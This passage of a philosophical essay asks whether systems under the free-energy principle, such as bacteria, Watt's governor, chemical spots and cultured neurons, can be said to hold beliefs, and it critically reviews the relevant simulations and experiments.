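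The statistical independence that a Markov blanket implies doesn't prevent anyone from measuring internal states, and biologists routinely measure enzymes inside cells and activity inside brains. Friston and his co-authors therefore read too much into the blanket when they say that internal dynamics are unmeasurable "by construction", because only the blanket is observable, and that we can say only that a system looks as if it is inferring. A researcher could give two groups of bacteria different histories of sugar, bring their receptors to the same present state, and compare their internal states. If those states differed, and differed more when the earlier readings were more reliable, that would be evidence of updating that neither a Markov blanket nor a map between paths can provide.

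## Whether the states can be wrong, and whether the criterion excludes anything

Suppose the experiment showed that bacteria with different histories of sugar exposure retain the difference internally, much as a good filter would. Many philosophers would still hesitate to say that the bacteria believe anything about sugar. A believer has to be able to get things wrong, and a useful test for belief has to exclude things like pebbles and steam engines.

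### What would count as a mistake

Error matters because it shows that what a belief is about can differ from what causes it. A hiker who takes a distant goat for a sheep believes that she sees a sheep. If her belief were about its cause, it would be about a goat, and it would be true. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, who hope to derive content from the free-energy principle, accept that a representation must be able to "get it wrong". They also point out that if two different objects can produce the same internal state, a theory has to explain what makes the state about one of them and not the other.

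The expected internal state is never wrong in this way. In a Gaussian system with a synchronization map, the belief it encodes always equals the posterior. In a technical appendix, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito define the encoded belief as the posterior, so their divergence is zero for every blanket state. *A tale of two densities*, however, leaves room for a mismatch.

The actual internal state departs from the posterior. In the three-variable example with the blanket at 1, the expected internal state is −½, and a random jolt may push the actual one to 0. We could say that the system has a mistaken estimate, or just that something jolted it. To call it a mistake, we need a standard that the state is supposed to meet. An average is not that kind of standard, since a man who is two metres tall is not in error for being far from the average height.

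Even a belief that equals the posterior can mislead. When the bacterium's receptor is occupied, the posterior probability that the water is rich in sugar is 75%, so the water is poor a quarter of the time. A probability of 75% is neither true nor false, but a statistician could measure its inaccuracy by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual state. The penalty is 0.29 nats in rich water and 1.39 in poor water. This kind of inaccuracy comes in degrees, which suits beliefs that are probability distributions. But the score makes sense only if we already know that the bacterium's internal state means 75%.

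The principle takes that meaning from the steady state, so the meaning changes with the bacterium's circumstances. Let an enzyme be active whenever the receptor is occupied. A biologist now moves the bacterium back and forth between its pond and a dish that has no sugar but contains a sweetener, which occupies the receptor 90% of the time. The belief that the active enzyme encodes then depends on how much time the bacterium spends in the dish:

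| Share of time in the dish | Probability of sugar-rich water, given an occupied receptor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The sweetener fools the bacterium if we keep to the first row, but if we recalculate for a bacterium that lives permanently in the dish, there is no error, because the active enzyme then encodes certainty that there is no sugar. Biologists would probably use the pond as the reference, since the receptor evolved there, and philosophers such as Ruth Millikan have based theories of content on biological function. But then the content depends on evolutionary history rather than on the bacterium's present steady state.

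Hallucinations raise the same difficulty. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, give hallucinations and delusions as examples of falsely inferring that something is there. Suppose a patient regularly hears voices in an empty room. Her auditory cortex is active while her ears register silence. If real speech produces a different average activity from silence, σ pairs her cortical activity during the hallucination with the empty room, and the theory implies that she believes nobody is speaking. If real speech produces the same average activity, two blanket states share an expected internal state but not an expected external state, so σ does not exist. To say that she is wrong, we have to interpret her cortical activity with a different map, perhaps one drawn from healthy people or from her own life before the illness.

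Friston might not be troubled by this. In his response to Kirchhoff's book, he remarks that in Bayesian inference "there is no truth pointing", and that the evidence for a model is its accuracy minus its complexity, so a good model may simplify. This is sensible advice about choosing models, but it doesn't address the patient's case, because her model's fault isn't that it is too simple.

### Where content might come from

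Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito's formal semantics starts from Egan's account of representation. For Egan, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses, the structures it maintains, the processes that operate on them, and the conditions in which the mechanism normally works. Researchers add a gloss about what the structures represent in the everyday sense. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito find a counterpart for each of the five components in the free-energy principle. The function is free energy, the algorithm is descent on free energy, the structures are internal states, and the process is active inference. For the normal conditions they use a "dual information geometry", which they think gives internal states content about the environment without anyone's gloss.

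Information geometry measures distances between probability distributions. An internal state belongs to two geometries, one for distributions over internal states and one for the beliefs about the outside that the theory assigns to those states. In the three-variable example, internal states of −½ and ½ encode Gaussians with those means and a variance of ½, and the KL divergence between the two beliefs is 1 nat. A change in the internal state therefore changes the belief by a measurable amount. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito argue that this link to the environment defeats the objection that covariation is not content.

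The geometry adds to σ a measure of how much a belief changes, but it doesn't explain why the belief has one content rather than another. If we reverse the sign of every encoded mean, or add 10 to each, all the distances stay the same. The synchronization map excludes these alternatives, but it does so by matching the posterior, so the expected internal state can't be wrong.

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito acknowledge that misrepresentation is an outstanding issue. They agree with Kirchhoff and Robertson that the principle's information measures capture only covariance, though they think this picture is incomplete. They suggest that free energy might serve as a sign of error, since it is high when a hypothesis explains the data badly. The bacterium example gives this some support. If the bacterium keeps its pond model in the dish, its average surprisal rises from 0.61 to 1.12 nats, because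 the receptor is occupied far more often than the model predicts.

But free energy depends only on blanket and internal states. If the bacterium encodes 75% when its receptor is occupied, free energy is 1.20 nats whether the water is rich, poor or artificially sweetened, so its value on any single occasion cannot be used to tell an accurate belief from an inaccurate one. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito also say that the external states in a generative model need not correspond to anything real. They prefer to speak of an organism's "ontology", the categories by which it makes sense of its sensations. Categories can be useful or useless, but it is harder to see how they could be false.

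Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy (2018) give a more definite account of error. They hold that the brain contains a hierarchical generative model and that a state's content depends on its role in the whole model. One of their measures of misrepresentation is the divergence between a belief and the posterior implied by the system's own model. Another compares the belief with the facts. A bacterium that encodes 75% in the sweetened dish has drawn the right conclusion from its model, but the model is false there. If it encodes 50% in the pond, where the model is correct, it has drawn the wrong conclusion, and its belief diverges from the posterior by 0.14 nats.

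This account adds an internal model that can differ from the actual environment. The free-energy principle lacks one because its model is the steady state. Kirchhoff and Robertson's objection applies here too, because a divergence measures error only if the belief already has content. Roles in a model can also be ambiguous. In the three-variable example, reversing the sign of all three variables leaves the distribution unchanged, so its structure alone does not determine whether a high internal value stands for a surplus or a shortage of sugar.

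Paweł Gładziejewski (2016) compares representations in the brain to maps. A map resembles its territory in structure, and it guides a traveller who relies on the resemblance. She can consult it before she sets out, and she can find out that it is wrong. If the map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, that explains why she ended up on the wrong side of the river. On this view, a misrepresentation is a mismatch that can make actions fail.

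The synchronization map provides some resemblance, but its definition doesn't require any part of the system to use that resemblance, and it doesn't allow for using it when the thing represented is absent. In the three-variable example without circulation, if someone holds the blanket at 0 when the internal state is −½, the internal state loses 95% of that value on average within three units of time, so there is soon almost nothing left to use. People who think about absent things pose the opposite problem. If someone plans a seaside holiday while looking at an office wall, her brain states may carry a lot of information about the sea, but under σ, their average counts as an estimate of whatever usually goes with a view of that wall.

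The missing bridge suggests that some explanations have to mention content, though opponents of representation can object, as they did with the clocks, that the mechanism explains everything without it. A full account of the traveller's driving explains how she got to the river, but to explain why a competent driver went there, we have to mention that her map was wrong.

### Swapping inside and outside

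Millidge and colleagues describe the principle as applying to systems with a Markov blanket "of any type and on any scale", which includes the pond around a bacterium. Swapping inside and outside was easy in the three-variable example because its two sides are alike, but the swap also works when the sides differ.

The surroundings often meet the criterion for inference more easily than the organism does. A synchronization map almost always exists if the side doing the inferring has at least as many variables as the blanket, and a pond has far more variables than a bacterium. Suppose the blanket has two variables, b₁ and b₂, each coupled to its own external variable, and the only internal variable is coupled to b₁ alone. If every precision is 2 and every coupling is 1, the expected internal state is −b₁/2 and the expected external state is (−b₁/2, −b₂/2). The expected external state determines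 both blanket variables and therefore the expected internal state, so by this criterion the pond has a complete estimate of the bacterium. The bacterium has only a partial estimate of the pond, because the expected internal state does not depend on b₂.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston accept the symmetry. They write that a particle's environment is also an agent that models the particle, and that nature's side of the inference concerns how best to dissipate the energy held in organised structures. They argue that anything that estimates statistics holds probabilistic beliefs, "whether the practitioner likes the word 'beliefs' or not". But statisticians call any function of the data an estimator, including one that always returns the same number. A stopped clock is an estimator of the time in this sense, but it would be odd to say that it has a belief about the time. In the same paper,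 they say that we need not assume that a particle is literally performing inference, so "belief" here seems to require only as-if inference.

### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, from which two metal balls hang on arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that regulates without representations. A computer might do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but the governor does none of this. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist calling the arms a representation mostly because the governor's parts act on one another by force.

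Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that the governor can nevertheless be fitted to the equations of active inference. They begin with ordinary mechanics. Let ψ be the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, I the flywheel's moment of inertia, G the load, and k a constant that relates the arms to the engine's torque. Then:

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

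The speed is constant when the arms are at an angle ψ₀ with cos ψ₀ = G/k. Close to that angle, the equation becomes approximately:

dω/dt = −sin(ψ₀)(k/I)(ψ − ψ₀)

Next they write a generative model "from the perspective of a governor". The governor observes the angle ψ, which is a hidden state x plus noise z. The hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α, with noise w of its own:

ψ = x + z

dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

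Let x̂ be the estimate of x, x̂′ its estimated rate of change, and π_z and π_w the precisions of the two noises. Apart from a term that depends only on the precisions, free energy is:

F = ½[π_z(ψ − x̂)² + π_w(x̂′ + α(x̂ − ψ₀))²]

Perception reduces F by changing x̂, and action reduces it by changing ψ. Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large, so that x̂ settles at ψ₀ almost immediately and only action (a) remains:

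da/dt = −(∂ψ/∂a) π_z(ψ − ψ₀)

Finally, they set π_z to k/I and ∂ψ/∂a to sin ψ₀, which turns this into the equation for the engine's speed. For example, if ψ₀ is 60°, k/I is 2, and the arms are 0.1 radians too high, both descriptions give a rate of change of −0.17.

The beliefs this description attributes to the governor are peculiar. The precision π_z is supposed to express the governor's confidence in its sensory input. But π_z equals k/I, so doubling the flywheel's inertia halves that confidence, although the arms are just as reliable as before. The estimate x̂ doesn't respond to evidence at all. The governor "expects" the arms to be at ψ₀ and acts until they are, so its expectation is false whenever they are at any other angle. A system can therefore have an expectation that is often false without anyone being tempted to say it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

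Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor is a category mistake, because the noise terms and the large α reflect an observer's uncertainty and choices. They compare this search to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the appropriate force. In a footnote, they add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They still think active inference is useful to scientists as a common language for control theory, biology and statistics.

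Their derivation starts from a model they wrote down, not from a steady state with a Markov blanket, so it doesn't show that the governor has a synchronization map. But proponents would find it awkward to exclude governors on this ground, since Friston, Da Costa and Parr didn't object to describing a mercury thermometer as inferring the temperature of a room.

### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, argue that the free-energy principle is just a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain by means of Markov blankets. Once a theorist has drawn a boundary and called its two parts "sensory" and "active", they can describe almost anything inside it as perceiving and acting. The paper also argues that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The governor illustrates this. Baltieri and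 colleagues obtained a working regulator because they chose a suitable target and a link of the right sign between action and angle. Watt designed the linkage to close the valve when the engine speeds up, and the minimisation of free energy does not explain that design.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on this critique, restates it as a modus tollens, an argument that rejects a claim because one of its consequences is false. It accepts the argument as valid but rejects a premise, arguing that nearly all high-dimensional systems have Markov blankets, if only weak ones. It also reads "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". If blankets are this common, the principle is very general, but having a blanket hardly distinguishes one system from another. The new labels help only where the tracking goes one way. In the pond example, each side tracks the other, though the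 pond tracks more closely.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston compare trying to falsify the free-energy principle to trying to falsify calculus. They answer the charge that the principle is nothing special by appealing to maximum entropy, a method that chooses the most spread-out probability distribution compatible with what is known. They say that describing a thing's beliefs by the principle is equivalent to describing the thing itself by maximum entropy, and that the principle therefore gives the best model an observer can have with the knowledge available.

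A principle of physics can reasonably be broad. The principle of least action applies to every thrown ball, which is no objection to it, but nobody uses it as a test for belief. The claim about optimality, if correct, concerns the scientist's model. A maximum-entropy model of a gas may be the best one available to a physicist who knows only the temperature and the pressure, but the gas has no beliefs. Proponents who defend the principle in this way therefore need a further criterion for belief. That criterion could be a matter of degree, just as only some of the things that have a temperature count as hot.

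### Attempts to narrow the class

van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, call the difficulty the pebble challenge. In their example, the molecules on a pebble's surface are its sensory states, the adjacent ones are its active states, and the rest are internal. The pebble responds to pressure and temperature and releases heat into its surroundings, so having active states does not set organisms apart. van Es and Kirchhoff also consider information length, which they explain roughly as the size of the range of states that a system can occupy while remaining intact. A single pebble has a small range, but a large beach of varied pebbles, each responding differently to water and weather, might come close to a bacterium.

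*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes mere active inference from adaptive active inference, and argues that only the adaptive kind makes autonomous organisation possible. Coupled pendulums show only mere active inference. An adaptive system can also change how it interacts with its surroundings, as bacteria do when they adjust the sensitivity of their receptors. This breaks the symmetry between a bacterium and its pond, because the pond makes no such adjustments. The requirement also excludes Watt's governor, whose linkage always turns the same arm angle into the same valve opening. But an engineer could add a device that loosens the linkage whenever the engine starts to oscillate. The modified governor would then meet the requirement, yet it seems implausible that the device would give it beliefs.

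van Es and Kirchhoff think that the ability to adjust one's interactions is only a contingent feature of autonomy. They define autonomy by two conditions from enactivism. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes helps to keep another one going and depends on another in turn. It is precarious if those processes would stop without that support. A cell's metabolism produces its membrane, the membrane makes controlled exchange with the environment possible, and the exchange supplies the metabolism. They find no such loop in the processes that shape and move a pebble. The governor fails as well, because the valve is fully open when the arms hang down, so the steam would flow without the governor's help.

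A candle flame, however, seems to meet the enactivists' criterion of autonomy. Its heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces more heat. Each process stops without the others. Enactivists could add conditions that exclude flames, but the result would still be a criterion for life. A liver cell is as autonomous as a bacterium in this sense, yet few people would say it has beliefs about the blood around it.

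Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. They think a brain is better described as having a model, if it implements a generative model and uses it to predict its sensations. Having a model may make it possible to imagine, consider what would happen if things were different and act voluntarily. In their view, the distinction is a matter of degree, and we are justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to testable predictions we would not otherwise have made.

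This criterion comes closer than the others to separating believers from governors. The governor has one valve opening for each arm angle and never compares alternatives. If someone reversed the linkage, the engine would race every time, no matter how often it had raced before. By contrast, a traveller who hears that a bridge is down can choose another route before she reaches the river.

Gładziejewski's account draws the line in much the same place. The angle of the governor's arms rises and falls with engine speed, and the valve depends on this correspondence. If the drive to the spindle slips, the arms hang too low and the engine runs too fast, which looks like a mismatch that makes an action fail. But the governor cannot detect that its arms are wrong or use them to prepare for a future load.

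Some proponents have tried to identify the relevant systems by how their parts are connected. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* singles out "strange" things, whose active states affect their internal states only by way of external states, so they look as if they infer their own actions. Watt's governor seems to meet this condition. If we treat the spindle's speed as the sensory state, the arm angle as the internal state and the valve as the active state, a frictionless valve affects the arms only through the steam, the flywheel and the spindle.

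An observer can also describe a system as considering the consequences of its actions when it does not, just as Baltieri and colleagues described the governor as perceiving. To show that a bacterium or an animal does consider them, researchers would have to find the mechanism that compares the alternatives or, in the animal's case, test its behavior. They could change what an action would lead to, let the animal learn of the change without performing the action, and see whether it then acts differently.

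## What simulations and experiments have found

Few researchers have tested the free-energy principle's claims on a specific system. Four studies partly do so: two simulations by Friston and his co-authors, a test on self-replicating chemical spots, and an experiment on living neurons. The studies differ in which of the four claims (covariation, as-if inference, actual inference and belief) they support.

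### A simulated soup

In the 2013 paper that introduced the free energy lemma, Friston also simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each had a position, a velocity and three electrochemical variables that followed the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos. Nearby particles affected each other's electrochemistry. They repelled each other strongly at close range, but those with synchronized electrochemistry also attracted each other with a weaker force. The particles flew apart, then came back together and settled into a clump that kept moving.

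To find a Markov blanket, Friston recorded which particles had interacted during the last 256 of 2,048 simulated seconds. From this record he built a matrix that links each particle to those it influences, those that influence it, and those that influence the same particles as it does. The eight most interconnected particles became the inside, the others linked to them became the blanket, and the rest became the outside. The inside formed a small loop, with active particles around it and sensory ones further out, rather like a cell. This procedure finds a blanket of influences but does not test whether the inside and outside are statistically independent given the blanket. When there is circulation, one property can hold without the other.

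Friston then tested whether the activity of the internal particles could predict the movement of the external ones. He condensed the internal particles' electrochemical activity into 32 patterns and looked for the combination that best matched the movement of each of the 82 external particles. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which preserves the rhythms on each side but destroys any link between them. For five external particles, the match was stronger than the best match in the reversed data. Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. If each particle had a 1 in 82 chance of passing this test, the probability of five or more passing would be 0.0034, and 0.00052 would be the probability of six or more. Both figures assume the particles are independent, although they exert forces on one another.

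The result is probably not due to chance, but "predict" overstates it. The patterns included internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, so the analysis could use activity that followed an external particle's movement. Friston points out that the internal activity behind the clearest match seemed to begin before the external movement, as it would if the internal states were modelling the external ones. It would also begin earlier if the internal states had caused the movement, a possibility Friston raises himself. The analysis never compares internal states with a posterior. The simulation therefore supports covariation, the weakest of the four claims, and the same test would also find covariation between Huygens' clocks.

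In further runs, Friston stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemistry, and each time the structure fell apart. He takes the intact structure as a sign of self-maintenance. The forces between particles offer a simpler explanation for the collapse, since particles attract each other only when they are in step, and those that cannot influence their neighbours have trouble staying in step.

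### Two chaotic systems in step

In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2021) tried to derive a blanket from equations of motion instead of assuming one. They coupled two three-variable Lorenz systems through their first variables, so that each system pulled the other's first variable towards its own.

The Lorenz equations do not come with a steady-state probability distribution in which to look for a blanket, so Friston and colleagues fitted a substitute system with noise. Its drift resembles the Lorenz drift at a set of sample points, but its steady-state distribution is Gaussian by construction. For a single Lorenz system, the substitute was still chaotic, and its attractor had a dimension of about 2.48, close to the original's 2.43. Its motion was highly correlated with the original's but not identical.

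In one study of two three-variable systems, the steady state was Gaussian, so Markov blankets could be looked for among the zeros of the precision matrix. The first variable of one system became the sensory state, and the first variable of the other became the active state. The remaining two variables on each side became the external and internal states. One external and one internal variable were highly correlated, although the two blanket variables lay between them. Given the sensory state, the 90% range for that external variable contained its actual value most of the time. The other external and internal variables had no statistical link to each other or to anything else, so the internal states carried no information about one of the two external variables.

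The synchronization map between the two correlated variables is a straight line, as it must be in a Gaussian system. The study shows that a chaotic system can have a blanket and a synchronization map, which is enough for as-if inference by expected internal states. It can't show more, because the encoded belief is again defined as the posterior. Friston and his co-authors do not claim that the original Lorenz systems have a Markov blanket, or that any given system has a synchronization map.

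One conjecture is that in large nonlinear systems, two variables are generally independent given all the others if at least one of them does not influence the other. If so, Markov blankets would be common wherever interactions are local.

### Spots that copy themselves

Pearson tested for a blanket in the Gray-Scott model, a system with only local interactions, without substituting a Gaussian model for its dynamics. In the Gray-Scott model, two chemicals diffuse across a surface, and one of them, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other. With suitable settings, the activator gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die.

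For each spot, Pearson recorded the average amount of activator in its core and in a ring just outside its edge. As the blanket he used the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge. He then estimated how much inside and outside reveal about each other, using 96,315 observations of spots from one long run:

| What the observer already knows | Remaining dependence between inside and outside, in nats |
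|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the state of a Markov blanket would reduce the dependence between internal and external states to zero. Knowing the concentrations reduced it by only about a fifth, and knowing the flux increased it by 73%.

The increase occurs because flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides of the edge, so fixing it links the two sides. Similarly, if two people each pick a number at random, knowing one number doesn't help you guess the other unless you also know the difference between them. Statisticians call a variable that depends on two others in this way a collider. A linear test would have missed the increase, since by that measure flux removed about 38% of the shared variance.

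Pearson also tried a thicker boundary. He took a band of the surrounding field, summarised it by six averages, and measured the dependence between the spot and a ring beyond the band. As a control, he did the same for disks of equal size placed where there was no spot:

| Width of band, in pixels | Empty disks, in nats | Spots, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No band, flux alone | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
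| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

The values below zero are estimation noise. A band 24 pixels wide, slightly more than the radius of a typical spot, does separate inside from outside. But it is too wide to be much like a membrane, because around a round spot it would cover about three and a half times the spot's area. The empty disks needed a thinner band. Pearson concludes that diffusion produces this screening anywhere in the field, and that it is not evidence of inference.

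Pearson tested only a precondition for inference and did not look for a synchronization map. Averaging each side cannot create the dependence he found, but conditioning on a fuller description of the boundary might remove more of it. The equations also lack the noise that the principle assumes. He conditioned on the boundary at a single instant, while the path version of the theory uses the boundary's history.

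Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, to see what it would prove if it behaved as expected. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as a supporter of the theory might have predicted. But a simple measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Anyone can compute such a free energy whether or not the spot infers anything, and Pearson argues that a fit counts as evidence only if it could have failed.

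### Neurons in a dish

Living neurons are a harder test than simulations because researchers did not write the equations that govern them. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) reported that cortical cells from rat embryos, grown in a dish, could learn to separate two mixed signals. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, compared responses of this kind with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) then used the theory to predict learning before it happened.

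A computer randomly switched two hidden sources on or off once a second. The cultured neurons received only pulses from 32 electrodes. Half of the electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. Each experiment had 100 sessions, each with 256 of these pulse patterns followed by about four minutes of rest. The main condition included 30 experiments on 21 cultures. Over about 14 hours, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly when source 1 was on and others mainly when source 2 was on.

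Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as a network of two units, one for each group. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and responds more strongly the further the total exceeds a threshold. The network's activity and learning both reduce the same cost function, which, given enough data, has the same form as the variational free energy of an observer trying to infer two hidden sources. A unit's response then corresponds to the probability that its source is on, the connection strengths to beliefs about how the sources mix, and the threshold to the prior.

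The model was fitted to the first ten sessions and then used to predict the other ninety. The predicted connection strengths differed from the later estimates by less than 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in the last session. These predictions could have been wrong, so they are much better evidence than a free energy fitted to the data afterwards.

The 4% error is less impressive than it sounds. The "observed" strengths were calculated from the responses with the model's own formula, not measured at synapses. The error can also be small even when a forecast misses what a unit has learned. Suppose a unit's average response is half its maximum, and its response differs by 40% of the maximum depending on whether its source is on. A forecast that assumed the unit had learned nothing would be wrong by only about 5%, compared with 24% for a perfectly selective unit.

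The researchers used the drugs to test the interpretation of the threshold. Bicuculline blocks inhibition and makes neurons more excitable, while diazepam strengthens inhibition. In the newly recorded cultures, the average response was 3.7 spikes per stimulus with bicuculline, 3.0 without drugs and 2.3 with diazepam. Both drugs impaired learning. In the model, an observer also learns badly if it expects each source to be on 80% or 20% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

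Isomura and colleagues conclude that excitability encodes the prior, but they calculate the prior from the average response, so a drug that raises the average response raises the prior by definition. The impaired learning is a real finding, but it could have an explanation that doesn't involve priors. Neurons that respond to nearly everything, or to hardly anything, give the learning process few differences to strengthen.

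### Whether a model without beliefs predicts the same

The model's learning rule for the excitatory connections makes this problem general. In words, it is:

change in strength ∝ average of (response × pulse) − average response × current strength

Connection strength is on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when a pulse and a response occur together. The second term keeps the strength from growing without limit. A neuroscientist who had never heard of the free-energy principle could write down this rule, fit it to the same ten sessions, and make the same predictions, because the cost function and the free energy are the same function.

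Isomura and colleagues reply that the principle sets the right balance between the two terms, and that simpler Hebbian rules correspond to biased priors and fail to separate the sources. This is a good reason to credit the theory with suggesting a successful rule, but it does not show that the culture has beliefs as well as following the rule. They also cite a theorem that any system that minimises a cost function under uncertainty can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference, which means too many systems qualify for that description. They accept that finding such a mapping is not enough to validate the principle, so they tested predictions.

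Their experiment therefore strongly supports as-if inference. It also partly supports actual inference, because the cells' responses came to depend on causes they never received directly, and the experimenters knew the true state of those causes. In the soup, by contrast, nothing distinguished tracking from causing. But the experiment did not test for a Markov blanket or a synchronization map, so its success supports a particular model of neural networks and does not confirm the general derivation.

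Later work has extended the experiment without removing this ambiguity. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, ran 27 experiments on 12 cultures with a much denser electrode array. Selectivity for the sources again increased, free energy fell and accuracy rose. This usefully replicates the learning, but Mayama and colleagues calculated free energy and accuracy through the same equivalence. Their measure of belief change also correlated at 0.78 with how varied the neurons' responses were, but they had calculated it from those responses. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), calls the 2023 experiment "the most direct evidence yet" that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. That may be true, but the evidence does not distinguish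 performing inference from following a rule that inference describes.

### A test that mere coupling would fail

Two features of the 2023 experiment make it hard to tell inference from simpler processes. Every session repeated the same 256 patterns, so a culture could have learned responses to those patterns without learning anything that applies to new ones. The evidence was also so strong that a graded belief would look the same as a switch. When only source 1 is on, about 24 of the 32 electrodes give evidence for it and 8 for source 2. For an observer who knows the mix, each electrode changes the odds by a factor of three, as each toss did in the two-coin reading of the coin machine. The difference of 16 electrodes makes the final odds 3¹⁶ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

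A better test would use new patterns with nearly balanced evidence, and would change how reliable the electrodes are. Suppose a culture first learns with the 75/25 mix and then with a 60/40 mix. Each electrode still delivers a pulse on half of the trials, so the overall amount of stimulation stays the same. Before the change and again after the culture has learned the new mix, the experimenters present two patterns it has never received. In one, 17 electrodes favour source 1 and 15 favour source 2. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Bayes' rule gives:

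| Pattern | Probability of source 1, 75/25 mix | Probability of source 1, 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 electrodes favour source 1 | 90% | 69% |
| 15 electrodes favour source 1 | 10% | 31% |

The experimenters would first have to use other trials to choose a rule for converting firing into a probability, and then keep to that rule. Otherwise they could adjust it until the numbers fitted.

If the neurons are coupled to the electrodes in a fixed way, their responses to the two patterns should not change. If they tire or become more excitable overall, both responses should move in the same direction. If they are inferring the sources, those selective for source 1 should respond less to the first pattern and more to the second, by amounts that depend on the new mix. Forgetting could also bring the two responses closer together, so the test also needs cultures that learn the mixes in the opposite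 order. In those cultures, inference should move the responses apart, which forgetting cannot explain.

According to *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021), a steady state with a Markov blanket rules out the kind of dependence between inside and outside that could count as memory, and memory appears only when the blanket is temporarily violated. The experimenters should therefore also record the culture while it is adjusting to the new mix, when any updating would be happening.

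If a culture passed, that would rule out fixed coupling, fatigue and simple forgetting, but not a Hebbian rule with the right balancing term, because that rule makes the same predictions as Bayes' rule here. Such a rule could be how the culture carries out inference, though, so the two explanations need not compete.
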